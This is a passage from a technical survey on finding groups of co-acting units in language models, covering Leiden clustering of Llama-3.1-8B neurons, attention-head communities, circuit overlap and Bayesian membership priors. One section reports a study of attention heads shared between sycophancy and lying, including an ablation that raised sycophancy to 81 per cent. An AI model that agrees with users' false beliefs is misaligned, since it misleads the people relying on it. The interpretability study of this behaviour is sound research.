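| Unit 1's entry in the first column | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units 4 and 5 share a community | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Memberships of unit 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Link probability for units 4 and 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Only the link probability is the same in all four tables. The number of memberships, which matters most for finding shared units, is meaningful only if the model rules out inversion and similar ambiguities.

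When the true table is known, as in a simulation, researchers can measure errors directly. Kaufmann and colleagues try every order of the columns and use the best match. They either count the units with any error in their row or compute the fraction of wrong entries in the table. Under both measures, an estimate with the wrong number of communities is a complete failure. Averages over all entries can hide errors on shared units. If the estimate for the six-unit network leaves unit 6 out of B, 11 of the 12 entries are correct even though the estimate misses the only shared unit.

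## Finding groups of neurons that act together in a language model

Nobody knows the true membership table for a language model, so researchers who propose groups of units have to test them by ablation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that act together in Llama-3.1-8B, without choosing any behaviours in advance. They used MLP neurons instead of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, supports this choice with evidence that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

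### From prompts to a graph

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages, with about 500,000 others aimed at particular behaviours. For each prompt x, Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. They gave neuron j in layer ℓ the score

a_ℓj(x) = |h_ℓj(x) × ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h_ℓj(x)|

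Here h_ℓj(x) is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most probable token. The product estimates how much the log probability of ŷ would change if the activation went to zero. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, the score is 0.6, and silencing the neuron should multiply the probability of ŷ by about e^(−0.6) = 0.55. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron that lowers the probability of ŷ can rank as high as one that raises it. As a check, the score recovered 61 to 93 per cent of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic, depending on the type of question.

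For each prompt, the researchers listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers, where influence is spread over more neurons. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so each list contains 150 of about 430,000.

The next step links neurons that often appear on the same lists. Raw counts would link frequently listed neurons to almost everything, so the weight of a link is a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance given how often each neuron appears. If two neurons each appeared independently on 10,000 of the ten million lists, they would appear together on about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. Appearing together on 36 lists would give a z-score of about 8, the minimum for a link. Two neurons that each appear on a million lists would appear together on about 100,000 by chance, so 26 more would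 be well within chance variation. The counts for different pairs are not independent, since each list includes at most five neurons per layer.

### Dividing the graph

The *Leiden algorithm* divides a graph into groups that do not overlap. It moves nodes between groups whenever this raises a score, then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process, with an extra step that keeps every group connected. Shilov and colleagues used a score called the Constant Potts Model:

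score = Σ over groups of [total weight of links inside the group − γ × n(n − 1)/2]

where n is the number of neurons in the group. Every pair inside a group costs γ, so merging two groups raises the score only if the average link weight between them is above γ, counting missing links as zero. For the two neurons that each appear on 10,000 lists, a pair on its own would need about 110 shared prompts to form a group at γ = 32, about 820 at γ = 256 and about 3,250 at γ = 1,024.

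No single value of the resolution γ suits every mechanism, so the researchers ran the algorithm six times, doubling γ each time from 32 to 1,024. They pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, each of which had appeared on more than 20 per cent of the lists. These neurons influence a very wide range of predictions, so some may have several functions, but the method doesn't assign them to any group. They may instead perform one general function that nearly every prediction depends on.

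### Three tests on new prompts

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. They measured the effect of each ablation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the model's normal predictions p and its predictions q after the ablation:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and the result is zero if the predictions do not change. For a given prompt, a group passes if it meets three conditions within the same set of layers.

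| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group's members | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to 0.50, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to 0.82. Without the third test, any group would seem sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction.

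A group that passes the sufficiency test accounts for what the MLP neurons in the tested layers contribute, not for the whole prediction, because attention heads and the MLP neurons in other layers continue to work normally. The researchers also tried every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers, so a group with neurons in six layers has 21 chances to pass.

### How much the groups explain

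The method found thousands of groups that pass. On 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least one group explained the contribution of at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 per cent for a single group explaining at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7 per cent of the prompts. The best single resolution, 256, covered 5.7 per cent, so pooling the resolutions nearly doubled the coverage.

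Some groups might pass by luck or because they contain one powerful neuron. To measure this, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and the layers it spanned. In this experiment, which used one million prompts, the original groups explained 9.94 per cent of prompts and the shuffled groups explained 2.91 per cent. The original grouping therefore more than tripled coverage, though luck or single neurons may still account for some of the prompts it explained. The 10.3 per cent figure comes from a separate experiment, so 2.91 per cent is not an exact baseline for it.

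The smaller experiment also compared ways of choosing the neurons. Ranking them by gradient alone reduced coverage from 9.94 to 6.31 per cent, and ranking them by activation alone reduced it to 2.72 per cent, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. In this pipeline, a neuron's activation is a weak indicator of whether the prediction depends on it.

At resolution 256, 5,281 groups explained at least ten prompts each, and a language model sorted these groups by what they seemed to do. It classed 42 per cent as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 20 per cent as suppressing or promoting particular tokens. Only 2.9 per cent concerned grammar, but they covered 15 per cent of the prompts explained by the sorted groups. These labels may be wrong or too broad. One group supports multiplication in plain arithmetic, prime factorisation and the conversion of kilometres to miles.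 This is probably one computation used in several tasks, so the group's neurons would not count as having several functions.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and studied six of its neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Removing all six changed the predictions by a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons but removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

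They tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers off, except for the always-on ones.

| Members kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only member left, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*, because the group's members contribute unequally and can partly replace each other.

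A membership table built by ablating one neuron at a time would have a zero for all six neurons on this behaviour. Ablating pairs, as in the gene experiments that Palla and colleagues analysed, would reveal more, since removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together has a much larger effect than removing either one alone. Testing only the whole group can wrongly include neurons, because the group can pass even if some of its members contribute nothing.

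Redundancy varies between groups. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe" in a warning about malware. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the group's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily reveal this neuron, so a survey that relied on this method would find critical neurons more often than neurons that others can replace.

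### One group per neuron

The Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group at each resolution. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this can force a neuron shared by several groups into only one of them. Pooling the groups from different resolutions allows some overlap, but whether this recovers a shared neuron depends on the link weights.

The six-unit example, in which unit 6 belongs to both A and B, shows why. Suppose the nine pairs that share a community are linked and the other six are not. The table gives the highest-scoring partition at each of three of the resolutions the researchers used.

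| γ | All links have weight 100 | Links in A have weight 100, links in B have 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5} |
| 64 | {1, 2, 3, 6} and {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} |
| 128 | six separate units | six separate units |

Unit 6 belongs to the same two communities in both cases, but community B never appears with all its members when the links have equal weights. When the links in B are slightly stronger, unit 6 changes groups between resolutions, and the pooled collection contains both communities in full.

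The ablation tests may not reveal the missing member, because the group {4, 5} can pass without unit 6 if that unit is redundant in B. Pooling can also produce too many memberships. A small group at one resolution may reappear inside a larger group at another, which gives its neurons two memberships for the same function. The number of pooled groups that contain a neuron is therefore a poor estimate of how many functions it has. Shilov and colleagues suggest overlapping communities as a natural next step.

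The method also misses groups that work across several token positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers before the last token, at positions the method does not cover. A neuron with one function at the last token and another earlier in the text would thus appear to have only one.

### Groups of attention heads

Other researchers have applied community detection to attention heads, with different definitions of a link. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the model's weights. If W is the matrix with which an earlier head writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix with which a later head reads from it, the strength of their connection is

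C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, Wang kept 1,051 unusually strong connections out of 28,512. The Louvain algorithm, a predecessor of Leiden, divided the heads into five communities.

One community of 30 heads contained all five known *induction heads*, which help the model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to predict repeated random tokens. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads provide redundancy,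 although each does little by itself.

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) instead linked attention heads whose outputs tend to be large on the same tokens. They used Louvain to group the heads of GPT-2 small into communities, then compared these with a known circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The circuit has 26 heads in seven roles. The communities scored 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with about 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the roles. The communities therefore carry some information about the circuit but are far from reproducing it.

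Heads that do not work together may also be active together because they respond to the same input. To test for this, Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated one group at a time and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of heads. To find candidate groups, Xu recorded for each input whether each head's attention was more focused than usual, then fitted an *Ising model*, which estimates how strongly two heads are associated after accounting for all the others. Xu clustered these estimates to form the groups, but used known head types to choose the number of clusters and which group to test.

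In two models with about a billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo, the groups passed the causal test. Removing ten heads from OLMo cut its accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent. The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. In OLMoE, the clustering found a pattern stronger than chance on one type of input, but removing the group of 22 heads improved the model's predictions on average. Removing random heads also improved them, but by less. Xu therefore treats a cluster as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

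### Groups of SAE features

Studies of SAE features use similar methods. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links two features if knowing whether one is active helps to predict whether the other is. It keeps the strongest one per cent of pairs, and Leiden then gives 814 clusters of at least four features. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies Leiden to features from models of single-cell biology and reports 141 modules. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the Ising approach that Xu adapted for heads. This approach can separate direct links from those that arise because a feature is active on most inputs. Shilov and colleagues use z-scores to handle the same problem.

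*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) starts from circuits instead of activity. The method simplifies many related circuits by merging features that play the same role, then clusters features that are often merged. In circuits for continuing number sequences, one cluster detects opening brackets and another detects repeated context. This comes closer to grouping features by function, but it requires finding the circuits first.

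Louvain can give different partitions on different runs. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) addresses this by running it 100 times, counting how often each pair of nodes falls in the same group, and clustering the counts. A unit shared by groups A and B might join each in half the runs. The counts would show this, but the final clustering puts the unit in only one group. The counts are also ambiguous, because a unit with weak ties to both groups could move between them in the same way.

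### Methods that allow overlap

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used a method that lets a neuron belong to several groups. Their table A has a row for each neuron in an MLP block and a column for each token in a body of text. *Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* approximates it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Here Z records how strongly each neuron contributes to each of k features, and Y records how strongly each feature is present at each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so the method can add features together but not subtract them. It keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Z then records which neurons belong to each feature and how strongly, and a neuron may belong to any number of features.

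The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified each set in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that" and measured the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases.

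The core neurons have seven memberships in Z, but they appear to have a single function, promoting days of the week. A table with an extra column for "weekday" could give them one membership. When the researchers applied the factorisation again with fewer features, it merged individual days into broader groups. The number of memberships therefore depends on k, which the researchers choose. They tested values up to 400. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale remain limited.

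*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses independent component analysis, a method neuroscientists apply to brain scans, to separate the outputs of MLP blocks into signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Each signal corresponds to a network in which every neuron has a weight, and a neuron can have large weights in several networks. *FNF* (2026) uses networks of this kind to test whether two language models belong to the same family. This test can work even if the networks do not correspond to separate functions.

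None of these studies uses an IBP. Algorithms such as OSLOM, which *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) evaluates, can also find overlapping communities without being given the number of communities in advance. An IBP model could add a posterior probability for each membership, but the size of the graph would be a problem. Shilov and colleagues searched 430,000 neurons, more than twice the number of objects in the largest network that Chen and colleagues analysed with the LFRM. These neurons form about 92 billion pairs. Leaving out neurons without links would make the graph smaller.

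## What shared components turn out to be

When a unit appears in several groups or circuits, there are four possible reasons:

- The unit is general infrastructure. It does something that almost every computation needs, whatever the task.
- The unit performs one specific computation, and several tasks use that computation.
- The unit is a multi-function component, which takes part in two or more distinct computations.
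- The sharing comes from the measurement, because the units are too coarse, the method for finding circuits is unstable, or the comparison between circuits is misleading.

These reasons can combine. An MLP block may appear in two circuits because some of its neurons serve one task and others serve the other, even if no neuron serves both.

### General infrastructure

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, naming the person who receives something in a sentence (indirect object identification, or IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. On each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used an attribution method to score all the attention heads and MLP blocks, and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted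 of the units kept on at least half of its prompts.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units belonged to all six circuits. These were 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads. One of the heads behaves as an *attention sink*. At the last token, it sends 76 per cent of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, which is the same for every prompt, and only 10 per cent to the body of the prompt, so it seems to support the model's general operation.

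Another of the heads attends mainly to tokens that matter for the task. It sends 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in IOI sentences. It may perform one lookup operation that many tasks use. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks store knowledge, convert tokens into useful representations or adjust information about position, but they did not test this.

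Some of the sharing may simply reflect the size of the blocks, since each MLP block in this model contains 8,192 neurons. The addition circuit included all 28 blocks, so any block in another task's circuit was automatically shared with addition. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. But the list for each prompt was limited to 24 units, and usually at least 20 of those were among the models' 26 MLP blocks.

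The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 | close to 0 for most pairs |
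| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits were made of heads and blocks, ablating the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much as that task. When they were made of neurons, most of the damage was specific to the task whose circuit was ablated. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit had 916 neurons and shared an average of 51 with each of the other circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about nine, so the overlap is larger than chance predicts, but each of the other circuits contained on average only about 6 per cent of the addition neurons.

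By itself, low overlap between neuron circuits is weak evidence that the neurons are specific to their tasks, because the circuits also varied greatly between prompts for the same task. The ablation results are stronger evidence, although removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Some neurons may also be infrastructure. The always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues removed from their graph are obvious candidates.

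### One computation in several tasks

Researchers often treat overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that 78 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification are also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that such results don't distinguish a shared algorithm from units that every task needs, so evidence for reuse has to include what the units compute.

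*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht and colleagues, provides such evidence for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month five months after October, the model can add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March. The researchers found directions in the activations that affect the answer when changed, and selected neurons in layer 18 whose outputs point in those directions. The neurons' activations rise and fall at regular intervals as the sum increases. The same pattern appears in questions about plain numbers, hours, months and weekdays.

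The lists that Shilov and colleagues used to check their method contain 28 of these neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. A membership table with one column for each task would therefore have 85 ones, even though the neurons take part in a single mechanism. A single column for addition would lose some detail, because some of the neurons are irrelevant for months and weekdays, where the sums are smaller.

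Researchers can also mistake one computation for several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia language models a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must predict D. They drew the tokens from one of four bands of frequency in the models' training text, or from a mixture, and extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model.

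Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation was variation between runs of the extraction method. In the largest model, only 15 per cent of the connections found were common to all five conditions, which made the circuits look specialised. But two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, hardly more than the 0.366 for circuits for different bands.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found only for one band. In the largest model, the resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 97 per cent of the gain on the band itself, compared with 81 per cent in the smallest model.

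The central copying mechanism, in which induction heads use the output of heads that attend to the previous token, also stayed largely the same, with between 85 and 100 per cent of it common to all conditions. In a table with a column for each band, these heads would have five memberships even though they perform one computation.

To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the extraction and transfer tests also found the difference. The study did not examine specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component, so the result for copying doesn't rule out either.

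Reuse is easier to recognise when a task consists of known steps. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, some needing a single rule and others combining rules. In one model, they removed the units that were in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for their component rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99 per cent. These extra units matter mainly for combining the rules, whereas units common to both kinds of circuit may simply apply the same rule in both kinds of proof.

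### Heads shared between sycophancy and lying

A language model is *sycophantic* when it agrees with a user's false belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether the same attention heads matter for sycophancy and for lying. The paper uses "lying" to mean a signal inside the model that separates false statements from true ones. For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their average output differed between two kinds of prompt, such as prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong.

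In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. Two random lists of 15 would share about one head on average (15 × 15/208 = 1.1). Across twelve models, between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were shared.

However, random lists are too easy a baseline, because even unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared four to seven times as many heads as chance. When Pandey replaced the lying task with a question-answering task that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore how far 13 exceeds about 5, rather than the 1 expected by chance. For prompts that instruct the model to assert a falsehood, the overlap with sycophancy in this model was only 6 heads, no more than for some unrelated tasks.

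The connections between the heads give stronger evidence. Pandey replaced the signal along one connection at a time and measured the effect on each task. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and lying had a correlation of 0.993. This suggests that information follows similar routes in the two tasks, which a list of heads cannot show, although a few strong connections could account for much of the correlation.

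Setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed accuracy at judging factual statements, which went from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads belong to both tasks if a one in the membership table means that a head's output differs strongly between true and false statements, but only to the task of resisting a user's false belief if it means that ablating the heads damages the behaviour. Other units may compensate for the missing heads when the model judges facts.

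### Distinct computations in one unit

The way a unit produces its output limits how it can contribute to different computations. A neuron in an MLP block always writes in the same direction, because the block multiplies its activation by a fixed set of weights. A neuron that responds to two concepts therefore adds a signal in the same direction for both, and later layers can distinguish the concepts only by using other active units. An attention head can write in many directions, depending on the information it gathers.

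Pandey's results include one of the closest examples of a head with distinct roles. Some of the heads that matter for sycophancy and lying also rank highly when a model agrees with a user's opinion on a contested question with no factually correct answer. But for opinions, these heads write in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. The absolute cosine between the two directions was below 0.14, where zero means a right angle.

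In the five models tested, the overlap across all three tasks was 51 to 1,755 times chance. These ratios depend heavily on model size. In a model with 208 heads, 51 times chance means four of the top 15 heads are shared. In a model with 5,120 heads, 1,755 times chance means 25 of the top 72 are shared, which is only a slightly larger fraction.

Different output directions also don't prove that a head performs different computations. A head that copies names writes one direction for Mary and another for John, but it is copying in both cases. The heads in Pandey's study might likewise compare a statement with whatever the model represents about it, whether that is a fact or an opinion. Makou and colleagues describe a similar result from Franco and colleagues in IOI, where a head that moves the correct name to the output can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates while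 keeping the same role.

Much of the evidence about neurons concerns what they respond to. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) combines several kinds of evidence that a neuron in an image network is polysemantic, compares the resulting score with a null baseline, and adds causal interventions. This is a stronger test than looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, but a neuron can be polysemantic without having several functions.

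Some neurons that look polysemantic may have generalised across related patterns. The ResNet50 neuron that fires for clock faces and combination locks may detect round dials with marks around the edge. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may respond to the form of the word. These neurons seem to have two functions when the concepts are named separately, but a broader description gives them one. Tall ground-walking birds also activate the clock and lock neuron, and this explanation fits them less well. A broad enough description can cover almost any set of inputs, so a good description also has to predict new inputs that activate the neuron.

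Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structures transfer between models with different architectures and training, and that they influence the models' behaviour. This suggests that networks don't combine concepts at random, and it is what we would expect if the combined concepts have something in common. However, superposition could also produce similar combinations in different models, because models trained on similar text learn which concepts rarely occur together and can safely share neurons.

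The evidence for reuse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one unit performs distinct computations. For addition and copying, researchers know roughly what the shared units compute. To make a comparable case for distinct computations, they would need to intervene on a unit and disrupt one computation while leaving the other intact.

### Units, connections and tied scores

Whether two circuits overlap also depends on whether researchers compare units or connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can perform IOI when all other connections are set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the correct name on every test prompt. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between random sets of the same sizes.

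| | Share of model in circuit 1 | Share of model in circuit 2 | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 67.7% | 73.0% | 64.2% | 54% |
| Connections | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

The 64 per cent overlap in units is unsurprising, because each circuit includes about 70 per cent of them. The overlap in connections is much lower, at 4.1 per cent, but it is more than twice the chance level. The penalty also reduced the overlap in connections. When the researchers changed only the random starting point, the circuits shared 18.5 per cent of their connections.

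The standard for success also affects how many different circuits can pass. In this test, a circuit only has to rank the correct name above one other name. With another search method that used a similar standard, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6 per cent. When that method instead selected circuits for reproducing the model's full predictions, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. The circuits therefore vary partly because they have to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

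Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task can have more than one circuit. If they are right, a one in the IOI column means only that a unit belongs to one of the circuits that can perform the task. They also found a path of three connections, through the first MLP block and a head in layer 10, that by itself chose the correct name 86.7 per cent of the time. In the full model, removing any one of these connections left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This redundancy resembles that of the neurons for "an".

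A circuit described as a list of units can also depend on connections that nobody selected. Makou and colleagues tested their copying circuits in two ways. The first test kept only the selected connections, while the second kept every outgoing connection from any unit with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

The choice of attribution method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Researchers who used one method for some tasks and another for the rest could mistake differences between the methods for differences between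 the tasks.

Even the order in which a program lists the heads can create overlap. Sheng and Fu compared two versions of a transformer with 1,024 heads, one with ordinary weights and one with 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. They selected the ten heads in each version that scored highest for a given proof task. The average overlap was 0.67 on prompts that both versions solved and 0.55 on near misses.

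But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the heads that came first in its numbering. Since both versions numbered their heads the same way, this tended to select the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03 for both sets of prompts. Two random sets of ten heads would have an average overlap of about 0.005, so some similarity remained. This test compared two versions of a model on the same tasks, but tied scores could also inflate the overlap between tasks.

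### What a membership count measures

The meaning of a count depends on what the columns represent. The table shows how many memberships a unit would have in each case.

| Reason for sharing | Example | One column per task | One column per computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General infrastructure | attention sink | one for every task | one |
| One computation reused | addition neuron | up to four | one |
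| Distinct computations | unit with two unrelated roles | depends on which tasks use each role | two or more |
| Measurement | head selected by a tie-break | any number | possibly none |

If researchers define the columns by task, a unit's count is the number of their tasks that use it, and splitting one task into several can increase it. If an IBP model infers the columns, it can combine tasks that use the same units. Suppose two tasks in the six-unit example rely on community A. With α = 1, adding a duplicate column for A divides the prior probability of the table by 120, a factor of 60 for the new column and 2 for the identical pair. The duplicate doesn't help the LFRM predict the links, so the posterior will normally favour one column. Whether to combine tasks is harder to decide for the addition neurons, because some tasks use only part of the group.

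The same preference for fewer columns can hide distinct computations. If the four units in community A perform two unrelated computations, always with the same partners, their links don't provide evidence for a second column, so each unit gets one membership despite having two functions.

In a network model, a membership count therefore measures how many groups of partners the model needs to explain a unit's links. It equals the number of functions only if each computation has its own group of units and the links reflect those computations. Otherwise, a unit can have more or fewer memberships than functions, so the count alone doesn't establish whether it has several functions.

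## Exchangeability when units differ by layer, type and popularity

Units may have the same partners because they compute something together, but also because they sit in the same layer, belong to the same type or influence almost every prediction. The IBP prior does not account for layer, type or influence because its rows are exchangeable. It gives a neuron in layer 2 and an attention head in layer 28 the same prior probability of belonging to any given community.

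Modellers sometimes assume exchangeability simply because it makes computation easier, as Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012) point out in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*. For example, Gibbs sampling for the IBP relies on exchangeability to treat each unit in turn as the last customer at the buffet.

### Arbitrary labels and known differences

Exchangeability is a sound assumption for neurons in the same MLP block. Renumbering the neurons and reordering the two weight matrices to match doesn't change the block's outputs. Training also usually starts from random weights with the same distribution for every neuron in the block, so any neuron could end up in any role.

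Layer numbers, however, carry information. A neuron in layer 2 can influence layer 28 on the same token, but not the other way round. *Distance Dependent Infinite Latent Feature Models* (Gershman, Frazier and Blei, 2011) describes a prior that uses known distances between objects. Under this prior, reordering the rows of the membership table generally changes the table's probability unless the distances are reordered in the same way. Units can therefore be renamed without changing the probability, as long as each keeps its layer. Full exchangeability would also require the probability to stay the same when layers are reassigned.

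Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, stress that exchangeability is an assumption about the source of the data. The assumption fails when something known in advance, such as a neuron's layer, predicts its memberships. Finding that some neurons have many memberships and others have none doesn't contradict it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, layer predicts membership. Shilov and colleagues found that groups that promote or suppress single tokens lie mostly in the last layers they studied. Neurons that complete partial words are most common in layer 0, and those for retrieval and computation are most common in layers 17 to 22. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, among groups of features, most concepts emerge in the first layer and more abstract relations are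 concentrated in later layers.

Many of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found have fewer than ten neurons, spread over two or three layers. Nine neurons drawn at random from 30 equal layers would cover about eight layers on average, and would fit into three or fewer only about four times in a million. An exchangeable prior therefore assigns very low probability to a common kind of group.

Mixing types of unit causes a similar problem. The 30 layers contain 430,080 neurons and 960 attention heads, so under an exchangeable prior a community of 26 units would include 0.06 heads on average. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also has 26 units, but all of them are heads.

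### When popularity looks like a second function

Units also differ greatly in how often they matter. Each of Shilov's ten million lists contains five neurons per layer, so an average neuron appears on about 3,500 lists (10,000,000 × 5/14,336). Each of the 17 always-on neurons appears on more than two million.

In the six-unit example, popularity can look like membership. Suppose unit 6 has links to all five other units. With a constant of −3 and weights of 4 within A and within B, membership in both communities gives each of these links a probability of 0.73. The full LFRM can fit the links equally well without memberships, because a popularity term of 4 for unit 6 also gives σ(−3 + 4) = 0.73. A basic LFRM has no popularity terms, so it can fit them only through memberships.

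Researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from the five links alone, but they could with a seventh unit outside both communities. It would link to unit 6 with probability 0.73 if unit 6 is merely popular, and 0.05 if unit 6 belongs to A and B. Researchers therefore need to include units outside the communities of interest and record which links those units lack.

Popularity terms assume that a popular unit is equally attractive to all kinds of partner. They can also hide shared units, because having several functions may be the reason a unit is popular.

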